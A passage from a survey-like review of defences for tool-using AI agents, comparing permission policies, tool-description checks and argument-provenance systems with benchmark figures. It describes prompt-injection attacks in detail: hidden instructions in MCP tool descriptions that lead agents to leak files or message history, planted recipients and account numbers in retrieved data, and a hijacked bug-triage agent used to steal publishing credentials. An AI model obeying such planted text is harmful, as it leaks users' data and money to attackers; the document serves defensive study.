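Four published systems put this idea into practice. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules that allow or forbid calls according to their arguments. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also limits how often a call may run and at what stage of the task. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) introduces the intent certificate, a short-lived server-side record of the actions and data that a request covers. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution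 for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the agent must attach a structured claim to each call, stating what the call will do and why the policy permits it. The server then compares the claim with its own records.

| System | Who writes the policy | What it checks | What follows a refusal | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model, from the request and the tool list; people can add fixed rules | Tool name and arguments | An error message, after which the agent can try another call; optionally, the run stops or the user decides | Two public attack benchmarks |
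| ToolFence | A language model, from the request and a reviewed tool list | Tool, argument values or their source, stage, number of uses | The agent learns of the block and continues; a second model reviews missing permissions | Four public attack benchmarks |
| Intent certificates | Fixed code, a language model or both, within the operator's standing policy | Type of action, data involved, size of the effect | Denial or a question to the user | 306 runs on tasks the authors wrote |
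| Action claims | The operator; the agent's claim adds no permissions | Agreement between the claim, the call and the server's records | Denial for a contradiction, human review for missing or uncertain facts | 136 scenarios the authors wrote |

Progent applies its "forbid" rules first, then its "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. A condition can require an exact value, a number within a range or text that fits a pattern. An employer can add permanent rules that no single-task policy can override. Progent can also run as a proxy between an existing agent and its MCP servers. This requires no change to the agent's code, but the proxy cannot check tools built into the agent.

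Intent certificates take effect before the model proposes anything. If the user asks for a summary of this month's records, the server removes the export tool from the list it gives the model. It also checks each call, because the model may name a hidden tool or misuse a visible one. In a test of 54 attack tasks, hiding tools reduced unsafe proposals from 89% to 59% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 50% to 44% for GPT-OSS-120B. When the server also checked the contents of each call, it accepted none of the unsafe proposals.

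Even when a certificate permits a risky action, the server can first save the call as a draft, calculate its effects in a dry run, or ask the user to confirm it. If a user asks to find duplicate records and then delete the one they pick, the server issues one certificate for the search and, once the user has chosen a record, another for the deletion.

Action claims build on these certificates. For a numerical limit, such as how many records a call may retrieve, the server requires that

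number in the call ≤ number in the claim ≤ number in the certificate.

If the certificate permits 10 records and the agent tries to retrieve 500, no claim can make the call acceptable, because the number claimed must be at least the number in the call and at most the number in the certificate. The server can look up every part of the claim that matters, so it does not need to trust the model's account of its reasoning, which Zhu and Wang consider unreliable evidence.

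### When the first policy is too narrow

A frozen policy can block legitimate work, because some requests do not reveal which tools they need. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first the agent only needs to find that email. But one item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, which requires permission to read the inbox and to post. One of those recent emails contains planted instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, so the legitimate and the malicious requests for more permissions both arrive by email.

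Progent handles this by separating changes that narrow the policy from changes that expand it. After a tool call, a language model first decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the result of the call. If it might, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy. A solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions implies another, then compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

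A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval from a person or from a rule set in advance. In the example, permission to read the inbox and post on Slack needs approval. Once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, Progent can restrict posts to that name without asking. Permission to forward the inbox would again need approval, even if the planted text had fooled the model that drafts the policy.

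Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but not that the approver makes the right decision or that the initial policy was narrow enough. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The solver now detects every such relaxation, so the second objection mainly applies when the operator approves all expansions automatically.

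When a call has no matching permission, ToolFence has a second language model review the exact arguments. This model may grant a permission for the current task, after which the agent must propose the call again and the ordinary check runs. Tool results cannot grant permissions themselves, but Li and colleagues report that the reviewing model sometimes granted overly broad permissions when an attack made a harmful action look like a necessary step in the task.

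### What the tests found

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on completed tasks. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion as a worst case, so monotonic confinement did not contribute to this result. The improvement came from the sensible rules the language model wrote, which ordinary code then enforced.

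With the initial policy frozen for the whole task, the rate was 2.5%, higher than with automatic approval, probably because updates also tighten rules as the agent learns specific names and addresses. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make. These figures may overstate how well the method works, since AgentDojo's requests already determine nearly everything the agent has to do. The tests also allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, so the policies mainly restricted tools that change or send something.

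ToolFence had a more varied set of tests. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3-max, an Alibaba model.

| Benchmark | Type of attack | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in retrieved data | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASB | Instructions in retrieved data or memory | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
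| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over many steps | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

On AgentDojo without attacks, the agent completed 66.3% of tasks with no defence, 64.3% with ToolFence and 43.1% with CaMeL. ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. Checking individual calls therefore seems to preserve much more of an agent's usefulness than fixing its program in advance. ToolFence's 29.4% on AgentLAB shows the drawback of this flexibility, although CaMeL did slightly worse there.

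Li and colleagues also tested ToolFence with one part removed at a time, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB. Without the argument checks, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the reviewer that grants missing permissions, the attack success rate stayed at about 5%, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% with the full system and 40.1% with no defence. Most of the security came from the argument checks, while the reviewer mainly kept an incomplete policy from blocking legitimate work.

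A separate test measured how much each added restriction helps. Permissions that named only the tool let through 254 of 285 unauthorised calls. Adding limits on the source of arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to five, without blocking any of the 227 legitimate calls. The size of the improvement depends on the mix of cases, because Li and colleagues added calls designed to break the stage and use limits. All five remaining failures came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, and a policy derived from the request will permit whatever the user has been tricked into asking for.

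The results for intent certificates are less encouraging. Zhu and Wang had three open-weight models write the certificates and propose the calls. In 198 runs with an attack or an ambiguous request, the server accepted 40 unsafe calls as drafts and executed none. The certificates don't fully explain why no unsafe calls were executed, because in a simpler test the underlying server also executed none without them. In 108 runs with harmless requests, the agent never finished a task without human review. It produced a usable draft in 36 runs and a malformed call in 67.

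The models correctly identified the type of action requested in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact data it concerned in only 18% to 58%. In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the call went beyond what the user had asked for, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. When Zhu and Wang applied stricter limits to the recorded runs, no unsafe drafts remained, but the number of usable drafts for harmless requests fell from 36 to 15.

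The tests of action claims mostly show that the software follows its own rules. It gave the specified answer in all 136 scenarios, including 96 with a serious contradiction, but the same authors wrote the scenarios and the rules. In a check based on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the server held all 12 attack calls for human review without the claims and denied them once the claims were added. That could spare reviewers some work and mistakes, but it did not block any call that would otherwise have run. The agent also has to write valid claims. On the first attempt, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 Next 80B gave the expected result in all 24 cases, and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B in only seven.

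Across these systems, an overly broad policy lets attacks through, and an incomplete one blocks the user's work. The model that writes the policy can also misjudge the tools. When Progent failed on ASB, the harmful tool's name and description usually resembled a legitimate tool's too closely. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust blocked every attack.

### Why a false description can redirect the agent

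A model relies mainly on the supplier's description to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. Legitimate descriptions often contain instructions, such as to look up a customer's number before requesting an invoice. A malicious supplier can use the same kind of instruction to request a step that serves its own interests. The malicious description can also affect how the model uses other tools, because all the descriptions are in the same context.

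In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated that an MCP tool that looked harmless could have hidden instructions in its description that led an agent to hand over private files. In a related demonstration, after the user approved a harmless description, the server replaced it with a malicious one. The agent then sent the user's message history to an outsider through a legitimate messaging tool from another server.

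*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* examines how widespread such weaknesses are in the client software that connects agents to MCP servers. It lists 57 threats to MCP systems and rates malicious tool descriptions 46.5 out of 50 for severity. Its tests, run in November 2025, exposed seven clients to four malicious tools, which tried to read sensitive files, record the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a remote program.

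Of the 28 combinations of client and attack, the clients stopped the attack in 16 and partly stopped it in seven. The attack succeeded fully in the other five, four of them in the coding tool Cursor. No client completely stopped all four attacks. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Some showed the user a dialog before running a tool, but the user had to scroll sideways to see long arguments.

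The study concludes that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Its results qualify that conclusion, because three of the clients that protected sensitive files did so through refusals by their model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another client might get the same refusals by using that model, and lose them after switching to a different one.

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) isolates the model's effect by testing nine models with the same surrounding software. The benchmark has 25 types of attack in 125 scenarios, each run three times per model. Attacks succeeded in 64.4% of the 3,375 trials. The rates below are averages over the nine models for attacks that involve a tool's description or identity.

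| What the attacker does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Uses a description to request unnecessary extra calls | 51.9% |
| Uses a description to change the user's arguments | 43.0% |
| Imitates a legitimate server | 94.8% |
| Imitates a legitimate tool | 58.5% |
| Registers a tool that overrides a legitimate one | 0.7% |
| Publishes a definition that does not match what the tool does | 57.8% |
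| Changes a tool's behaviour after gaining trust | 56.3% |
| Changes the server's list of tools after setup | 76.3% |

COPEX also has a "tool poisoning" category, with a rate of 26.7%, but it covers false results from security checks, not false tool descriptions. A language model judged success for 15 of the 25 attack types. A second judge agreed with it in 84.2% of the trials that both assessed, so small differences between rates are unreliable.

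Success rates varied widely by model. Descriptions that changed the user's arguments always succeeded against Gemini 3.1 and never against Claude Opus 4.7. Descriptions that requested extra calls succeeded in 80% of trials with GPT-5.5 but never with Llama 3.2 or Qwen 2.5, each with about three billion parameters. These small models may have been less able to follow the extra instructions.

### Checking a description before and after approval

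An allow-list limits the agent to servers and tools that somebody has approved. It should identify each server by something an impostor cannot copy, such as a cryptographic key or a verified address, because look-alike servers fooled the models in nearly every COPEX trial. An allow-list also puts fewer tool descriptions in the model's context, so fewer suppliers can influence the model. Approving every server in a public catalogue would offer little protection. The MCP threat-modelling study cites work by Hasan and colleagues, who found tool-poisoning weaknesses in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers.

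Strict schemas limit the form of a tool definition. The client can require a fixed set of fields, cap the length of descriptions, and reject any parameter without a declared type and purpose. At each call, it can reject arguments that the approved definition does not include. If an addition tool accepts only two numbers, the agent cannot put the contents of a file into the call. However, many useful tools need free text, and a schema cannot distinguish an ordinary email from a confidential document.

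A digital signature shows who published a tool definition and that nobody has changed it since. The supplier signs the definition with a private key, and the client verifies it with the matching public key. This stops an outsider from altering a description on its way to the client, but the supplier, or someone who has stolen the supplier's key, can still sign a new, harmful version.

A digest covers that case. When the user or an administrator approves a tool, the client computes a short fingerprint of the complete definition and stores it:

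```
approved = digest(server, tool name, description, parameters)
```

The client recomputes the digest each time the server sends the definition. Even a one-character change produces a different digest, so the client can withhold the tool until someone reviews the new version. The software must arrange the fields in the same order each time, or harmless formatting differences will change the digest. If the client checked only the signature, it would accept a new version from the same supplier without review.

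The renewed review should show the old and new descriptions side by side, since few people will notice a sentence added to a long text they approved months ago. It should also cancel permissions based on the old definition. Zhu and Wang's design ties each intent certificate to a version of the tool registry, so changing a tool invalidates the certificate, although their prototype does not yet do this. Frequent updates are a problem because people who have to approve many harmless changes tend to stop reading them.

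The MCP threat-modelling study recommends signatures, definitions that nobody can change without registering the tool again, and automatic scanning at registration. Its experiments measured how existing clients behave, but did not measure how much these additions would help. In COPEX, Birhan and colleagues tested scanning by using Claude Haiku 4.5 to inspect the user's request, each tool definition at registration and each tool result. This reduced the average attack success rate from 80.6% to 41.2% across eight types of attack and four models.

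The scanner's effect depended on the type of false definition. For definitions that did not match what the tool does, the average attack success rate fell from 85% to zero. For descriptions that requested extra calls, it fell only from 75% to 70%. For those that changed the user's arguments, it rose from 55% to 60%, but this rise means little because each scenario was run only once. COPEX also counts an attack as unsuccessful when the scanner blocks the user's request, so a scanner that blocked harmless requests too could still score highly. And because the scanner reads each definition only at registration, it misses later changes, which a digest would detect.

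None of these controls protects against a harmful description that somebody approved at the start. The signature will be valid, the digest will match, and the client will keep delivering the harmful text to the model. ToolFence limits the damage by keeping two versions of the tool list. The agent sees the supplier's descriptions, but the model that writes the permissions sees only a reviewed list of tools, parameters and effects. A false description can therefore lead the agent to propose a bad call, but it cannot add a permission for that call. Some harmful calls still get through, with an attack success rate of 6.1% on MCPTox.

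A tool with an accurate description may still do things the description doesn't mention. The supplier can change the tool's program without changing its definition, so neither a signature on the definition nor a digest will reveal the change. If the tool runs on the user's computer, a sandbox can restrict which files and websites it reaches. If it runs on the supplier's server, the user can limit only what the agent sends, and the supplier can misuse anything in a permitted call.

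## Wrong values in the right call: checking where each argument came from

An agent can call the right tool, and the tool's description can be accurate, yet the call can still do harm if an attacker has chosen one of the arguments. Suppose the web page in the earlier example contains a false email address for the user's manager but no instructions. The agent summarises the page and sends one email, as the user asked, but the email goes to the attacker.

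Wang, Ma and colleagues call this parameter poisoning in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026). It is essentially the parameter manipulation described earlier. The false value may be a recipient, an amount, a location or anything else that matters to the task. The attacker can write wherever outsiders can, such as in an email, a review or the note on a bank transfer, but cannot change the user's request, the tools or protected records. In one example, the bank's stored record of a payee remains correct, but the agent sends the money to an account number from the attacker's text.

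A defence that looks for unexpected tool calls will miss an attack that changes only the arguments. The prompt-injection survey by Wang and colleagues tested Progent and MELON, which runs the task a second time in altered form and compares the tool calls. Both cut the success rate of tool-switching attacks to nearly zero, but neither did much better than no defence against attacks that alter arguments. In these tasks the correct value appears only in the retrieved data, so a rule written from the user's request cannot include it.

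### Why schema checks pass the call

A tool's schema lists its arguments and the type of value each one accepts. A mail tool might require the recipient to be an email address, and an attacker's address would meet that requirement. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but its examples of invalid input are a date in the wrong format and a value out of range. Such checks catch mistakes the model makes in format or range, but they don't detect a well-formed value that came from the wrong source.

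A more detailed schema helps somewhat. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an email tool distinguish drafts from sent messages, internal from external recipients, and approved recipients from those the agent inferred. A ban on external recipients would stop the email to the attacker but not an email to the wrong colleague, and it would block any task that involves writing to a customer.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) explains in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* that a schema covers names and types, but not whether the source of a value had the authority to set it. When an automated software test fails, its log may determine which file a coding agent repairs. The log should not determine whether someone has approved the repair, even if it contains the word "approved". A schema check would not catch this misuse because both values have the correct type.

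*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested two other simple checks on 200 calls with corrupted arguments. A list of permitted tools and a check that the type of action matched the user's request each let through all 200.

### Why one rule for the whole call fails

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, finds that legitimate tools can become unsafe when their arguments come from untrusted values, so it recommends tracing the source of each argument. A simpler design would give the whole call a single label and block it if any part came from an untrusted source.

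*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this cannot work for tasks that combine trusted and untrusted data. The proof needs only two calls to the same mail tool. In both, the user has asked for a summary of a web page and named the recipient.

| Call | Source of the recipient | Source of the body | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email the user requested | User | Web page | Allow |
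| The hijacked email | Web page | Web page | Block |

The rule must either block every email that contains data from the web, including the one the user requested, or allow such emails, including the hijacked one. Changing the threshold does not help, because the two calls have the same least trusted source and differ instead in which argument the page set.

Payments work the same way. In an example from *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to a particular account. The agent may take the amount from the invoice but must take the account from the user. PROVISO learns such distinctions from examples and compares the proposed action with an alternative, so it offers no fixed guarantee about any particular call.

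The proof applies to monitors that decide on each call from a single trust label. CaMeL's policies check the sources of each argument separately and can tell these two emails apart, although Fan and colleagues describe CaMeL, too, as working at the level of the whole call. This matters for their experiments, some of which use a simplified version of CaMeL.

### PACT: a separate rule for each argument

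Fan and colleagues' own system, PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), gives each tool a contract that assigns every argument a role. The role determines how trustworthy the argument's source must be.

| Role | Typical arguments | Least trusted source accepted by default |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, web address, file path, bank account | User |
| Command | Shell command, database query that changes data | User or trusted software, depending on the tool |
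| Credential | Password, token, key | Trusted software |
| Content | Message body, summary, report | External |
| Selector | Record number, filter, search handle | Set for each tool |
| Control | Options such as "overwrite" | A cautious default |

PACT ranks sources in a fixed order:

trusted software > user > tool output > external

"Tool output" means structured results from internal tools, while "external" covers web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services. Every value has a tag that records the set of its sources, O, and its level of trust, τ. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

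(O₁, τ₁) merged with (O₂, τ₂) = (O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂))

When two values are combined, the result keeps the sources of both and takes the lower level of trust. If the agent adds a sentence from the user to text from the page, the combined text has both as sources but only external trust. The tag also lists any conditions the value still has to meet, and a combined value has to meet the conditions of both.

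Just before the call runs, PACT checks three things for every argument:

```
trust of the value  >=  minimum trust for this argument
sources of the value include none that the contract forbids
all required conditions have been met
```

If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call. For the email to the manager, the default rules give these results:

| Value | Role | Trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
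| Body summarised from the web page | Content | External | Pass |
| Recipient taken from the web page | Target | External | Block |
| Recipient typed by the user | Target | User | Pass |
| Recipient read from the contacts file | Target | External | Block, unless a trusted procedure certifies it |

The last row is a problem because the user said only "my manager" and the address comes from the contacts file. PACT gives retrieved files external trust by default, since an attacker may have written them. The contract can solve this by naming a trusted procedure, such as a lookup in the company directory, to certify the address. The certificate specifies which failed check it covers, which roles it applies to and how much trust it can confer, so a certificate for a recipient cannot be used to justify a command. The address's tag still lists its original sources after certification.

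Santos-Grueiro's system similarly lets trusted code take a file path from a log, validate it and release it for use as a path, but not as an approval or a choice of tool. In 400 test runs of a coding agent, no unauthorised value, effect or call got through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. Most of the other runs ended when the agent produced output the software could not parse or attempted an unauthorised change.

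PACT needs the list of sources as well as the trust level because text can pass through several tools. A tool that reformats a web page may return its result as "tool output", which has a higher trust level than "external". But the page stays on the list of sources, so a contract that forbids web pages still blocks the value. When Fan and colleagues removed this record of earlier sources in a controlled test, the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%, while the share of legitimate calls allowed did not change.

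### PACT's results with perfect and inferred labels

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT with ideal provenance, meaning that they supplied the correct source of every value. Across 17 scenarios, PACT allowed all nine legitimate calls and blocked all eight attacks. Their simplified version of CaMeL also blocked every attack but allowed only three legitimate calls. Their version of FIDES allowed six legitimate calls and blocked three attacks. The test compared decision rules rather than the original systems, and Fan and colleagues designed each scenario around the difference between content and authority. The perfect score therefore confirms that PACT's rule is sound when its inputs are correct.

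Another test with ideal provenance measured how much roles help. PACT blocked every attack with or without them. It allowed 8.3% of legitimate calls when it treated each call as a single unit, 58.3% when it applied one threshold to all of a tool's arguments, and 100% when it used roles.

Correct labels are hard to obtain in a working agent. CaMeL's interpreter can track where a value came from because it runs the program that computes it. PACT works with an ordinary agent, whose model reads the page and writes each argument as new text, so PACT has to infer afterwards where that text came from. It first looks for an exact match in the user's request and earlier tool results, then for recognisable transformations of known values. If it finds neither, it assigns low trust to targets, commands and credentials, and queries a language model about the rest.

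PACT also drafts the contracts from the names, types and descriptions of a tool's arguments. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the correct role to 87.1% of arguments and the correct provenance to 77.4%.

Fan and colleagues used these inferred labels to test PACT on AgentDojo with five models. On the three strongest, PACT and CaMeL both blocked every attack, and PACT completed more tasks than CaMeL.

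| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT | Successful attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 1 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 1 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 3 of 27 |

The usefulness result is stronger than the security result. PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL with each model. But Fan and colleagues used only AgentDojo's 27 attacker goals, not its 629 pairings, and the undefended models already resisted nearly all of them. Full security on the three models means PACT stopped five attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. For the other two models, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper gives 96.3% security in its text and 100% in its results table, a difference of one attack.

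The effect of labelling errors depends on their pattern. In a simulation with half of all roles mislabelled at random, PACT and some additional policies still blocked 88% of attacks. When the software labelled every target as content, they blocked 40%. A naming convention that the software consistently misreads could therefore do more harm than many scattered mistakes. Fan and colleagues consider excessive trust in a tool's output the most important remaining error, because it lets external data set a recipient or command.

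People can reduce these errors by reviewing the contracts for tools that send, pay or delete. In a seven-day trial with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes in total. PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. The trial was small, but it suggests that writing contracts doesn't have to take much work.

*Agenra* records where each value came from instead of inferring it. The agent passes a reference to a stored value instead of writing it out, and the monitor retrieves the value with a record of the call that produced it. An "origin rule" can then require, for example, that the body of an email come from a successful run of a tool that removes sensitive details. The same text from any other call does not qualify. The records are exact only if every tool declares all the data it reads.

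### What PACT excludes

PACT does not address attacks that call a dangerous tool with trusted argument values. For example, an attacker could have the agent delete a folder using only a path that the user supplied earlier. Permissions limited to the current task can stop some of these attacks by blocking the deletion tool altogether.

PACT also doesn't cover harmful text in an argument that is allowed to contain external content. As with CaMeL, text on the web page can still make the summary that reaches the manager false. If the manager also uses an agent to read email, that agent receives text written by a stranger but sent from a colleague's account. Santos-Grueiro's design treats such text as untrusted again whenever it reaches another agent or tool, but this works only if the record of the text's source is passed along with the text.

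### When a trusted source supplies the wrong value

A provenance check can also accept a value from a reliable source that isn't the one the user wanted. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a summary to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The check accepts the address because the directory is a trusted source. An outdated entry, an old email thread or a document planted by an insider can cause such an error without any injected instructions.

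Their system, IntentFlow, compares the value itself with what the user authorised. Before the call, a language model turns the user's request into a list of expected recipients, file paths, participants and other values. A manually maintained directory maps phrases such as "my manager" to a single address. Arguments that determine whom or what the call reaches must match the list of expected values or appear in the request, and must also pass a provenance check.

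Ameur and colleagues tested 50 calls that each contained a wrong value from trusted material. Checking provenance alone let all 50 through. IntentFlow blocked all 50 and allowed all 50 comparable legitimate calls. A simplified check modelled on CaMeL also blocked the 50 wrong calls, but it rejected 16 legitimate ones because it required each value to appear word for word in the request.

On the same 200 corrupted calls, attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time with provenance alone and 12.0% with IntentFlow. The 24 attacks that got past IntentFlow all altered content, such as the subject of an email or the text of a file. None of the 134 attacks on recipients, paths and similar arguments got past it.

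These tests supplied the correct user intent, argument roles and labels for injected documents, just as Fan and colleagues' first tests supplied the correct provenance. When the software had to infer roles for 150 arguments from six outside suppliers' tools, it missed 25.9% of those that needed the strict check, so IntentFlow would skip the check for them. Ameur and colleagues have not yet tested the complete system with inferred intent and roles, and the rate would probably be higher than 12.0% in a deployment without hand-written roles.

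IntentFlow suits requests that refer to a value the software can look up in advance. It has more difficulty when the value appears only in retrieved data. For example, if the user asks the agent to email the summary to the author named on the page, the address might be missing from both the request and the directory.

### AuthorityFlow: the request decides which source to trust

Wang, Ma and colleagues designed AuthorityFlow for this kind of request. It works out from the user's words which source may determine which fact. The page may determine the recipient's address if the user wants to write to the author named on it, but not if the user wants to write to their manager. PACT's default contract would block an address from the page in both cases, because it always treats a recipient as a target and the page as external.

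AuthorityFlow first divides each tool result into passages with a single origin. For example, a bank transaction contains an amount that the bank recorded and a note that the sender wrote. Each passage receives a basic rating of high, low or unknown authority, and a claim within the text that it is official cannot raise the rating. AuthorityFlow then combines these ratings with the user's request and the tool descriptions to fill in a table:

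A(source, fact) = 1 if the source may settle the fact in this task, and 0 otherwise.

It freezes the table before checking any value the agent proposes, so neither the value nor the agent's reasons for choosing it can change the table.

When the agent proposes a call, AuthorityFlow traces each important argument back through the facts it depends on:

source → evidence → fact → argument

The recipient of the example email depends on two facts: who the manager is and what that person's address is. Tracing both prevents the agent from justifying an address merely because it appears somewhere in the context. A fact is valid only if

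(the evidence supports the fact) AND (every source of that evidence may settle the fact).

The call runs only if all the facts behind its important arguments are valid. The page states that the false address belongs to the manager, but the address fails because the page has no authority to establish that fact. An address the agent misremembers from the contacts file also fails because, although the file has the authority, its contents do not support that address.

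Wang, Ma and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system to measure their effects, using the model Qwen3.6-27B. The check on sources provided most of the security. Without it, the attack success rate rose from 9.03% to 62.50%. Without the check on evidence, the rate rose to 28.47%. Adapting trust to the request mainly made the agent more useful. When they replaced the task-specific table with fixed levels of trust, the attack success rate fell slightly to 7.64%, but the agent completed only 59.72% of ordinary tasks instead of 82.64%.

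### Security against completed tasks

To test AuthorityFlow, Wang, Ma and colleagues built FactAuthBench, an extension of AgentDojo with 144 paired cases. Each pair uses the same user task with and without the attacker's data. An attack succeeds if the value the attacker wanted appears in a call that runs.

| Defence | Benign utility, Qwen3.6-27B | Attack success, Qwen3.6-27B | Benign utility, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o |
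|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28% | 93.06% | 81.94% | 57.64% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 92.36% | 69.44% | 84.72% | 59.72% |
| MELON | 86.81% | 79.17% | 79.17% | 43.06% |
| DRIFT | 86.11% | 39.58% | 79.86% | 37.50% |
| CaMeL, with its policies | 43.75% | 0.69% | 39.58% | 2.08% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.64% | 9.03% | 73.61% | 5.56% |

Only CaMeL and AuthorityFlow reduced the attack success rate below 10%. With Qwen3.6-27B, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and 13 against AuthorityFlow, but CaMeL completed 63 ordinary tasks and AuthorityFlow 119. With GPT-4o, three attacks succeeded against CaMeL and eight against AuthorityFlow, while CaMeL completed 57 tasks and AuthorityFlow 106. The difference of five attacks with GPT-4o could be due to chance, but the difference in completed tasks is large with both models.

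The better choice depends on how often attacks occur and how much they cost. Suppose one task in a hundred contains such an attack, and a failed task costs only the value of completing it. By the Qwen figures, CaMeL is the better choice if a successful attack costs more than about

(99 × 56) / (1 × 12) = 462 completed tasks,

where 56 is the number of extra tasks AuthorityFlow completed and 12 the number of extra attacks it let through. If one task in ten contains an attack, the figure falls to 42. A fraudulent payment could easily cost more than either figure, while a meeting invitation sent to the wrong colleague usually would not. An organisation could therefore use CaMeL for payments and AuthorityFlow for calendars.

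Blocking an attack can still leave the user's task unfinished. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed only 27.08% of tasks with AuthorityFlow and 29.17% with CaMeL. Wang, Ma and colleagues added a repair step that proposes a new value and sends it through the same checks. This raised completion under attack to 58.33% with Qwen3.6-27B and 60.42% with GPT-4o, without increasing successful attacks.

AuthorityFlow also relies on a language model for its checks. With Qwen3.6-27B as both the agent and the verifier, the attack success rate was 9.03%. It rose to 15.28% with GPT-4o as the verifier and to 24.31% with Llama 3.3 70B, and in both cases fewer ordinary tasks succeeded. The verifier has to read the attacker's text to judge whether it supports a fact, so the attacker might mislead the verifier too. CaMeL's policies are ordinary code, so they do not have this weakness.

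*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, which uses ordinary software for more of the decision. Before the agent reads any outside data, a planning model declares which tools' results may supply each sensitive argument. In a travel task, a flight code must come from the flight search, so one planted in a hotel listing is not allowed. The software first searches the flight results for the exact code and calls a language model only if it finds no match.

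With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%. Without the check on argument sources, the rate was 18%. AuthGraph completed 76% of tasks, compared with 53% for CaMeL. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, 2% of attacks succeeded against AuthGraph, and it completed 51% of tasks. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed no tasks. These benchmarks include many attacks that add a call, so the results are not directly comparable with those on FactAuthBench.

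AuthGraph cannot help if the attacker has altered the flight search's own data, because the false code then comes from the approved source. AuthorityFlow assumes that protected records are intact, and IntentFlow assumes that its directory is correct. An organisation that uses any of these systems therefore also has to control who may change the sources it trusts.

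## Leaked credentials: keeping secrets outside the agent

The controls described so far limit the calls an agent can make. An attacker who obtains the agent's password, key or token can contact the service directly from another computer, where those controls don't apply.

According to Cline's security advisory, in February 2026 someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of the AI coding agent's command-line program on npm, a public registry from which developers install software. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a separate agent framework. The attacker probably got the token through a weakness that the security researcher Adnan Khan had described eight days before the altered version appeared. Cline used an AI agent to sort the bug reports that people filed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By filing a report with malicious text,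 an attacker could take control of that agent and use it to reach the credentials for publishing releases. Cline fixed this weakness after Khan's disclosure and began replacing its credentials, but the stolen token still worked.

### Five stages of a credential leak

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides credential leaks into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence.

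A reusable secret can enter the agent's surroundings when a user pastes a key into the chat or a developer writes one into a prompt or configuration file. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 keys, and any program on the same machine could read the credential files of two agents.

Such exposure is common. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, found about 23.8 million in code that developers added to GitHub in 2024. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) gives GitGuardian's count for 2025 as nearly 29 million and reports that AI-assisted contributions leaked secrets at twice the human rate. The assistants may not have caused the difference, since developers may use them more often for code that connects to outside services.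 The counts also don't show how many of the secrets still worked.

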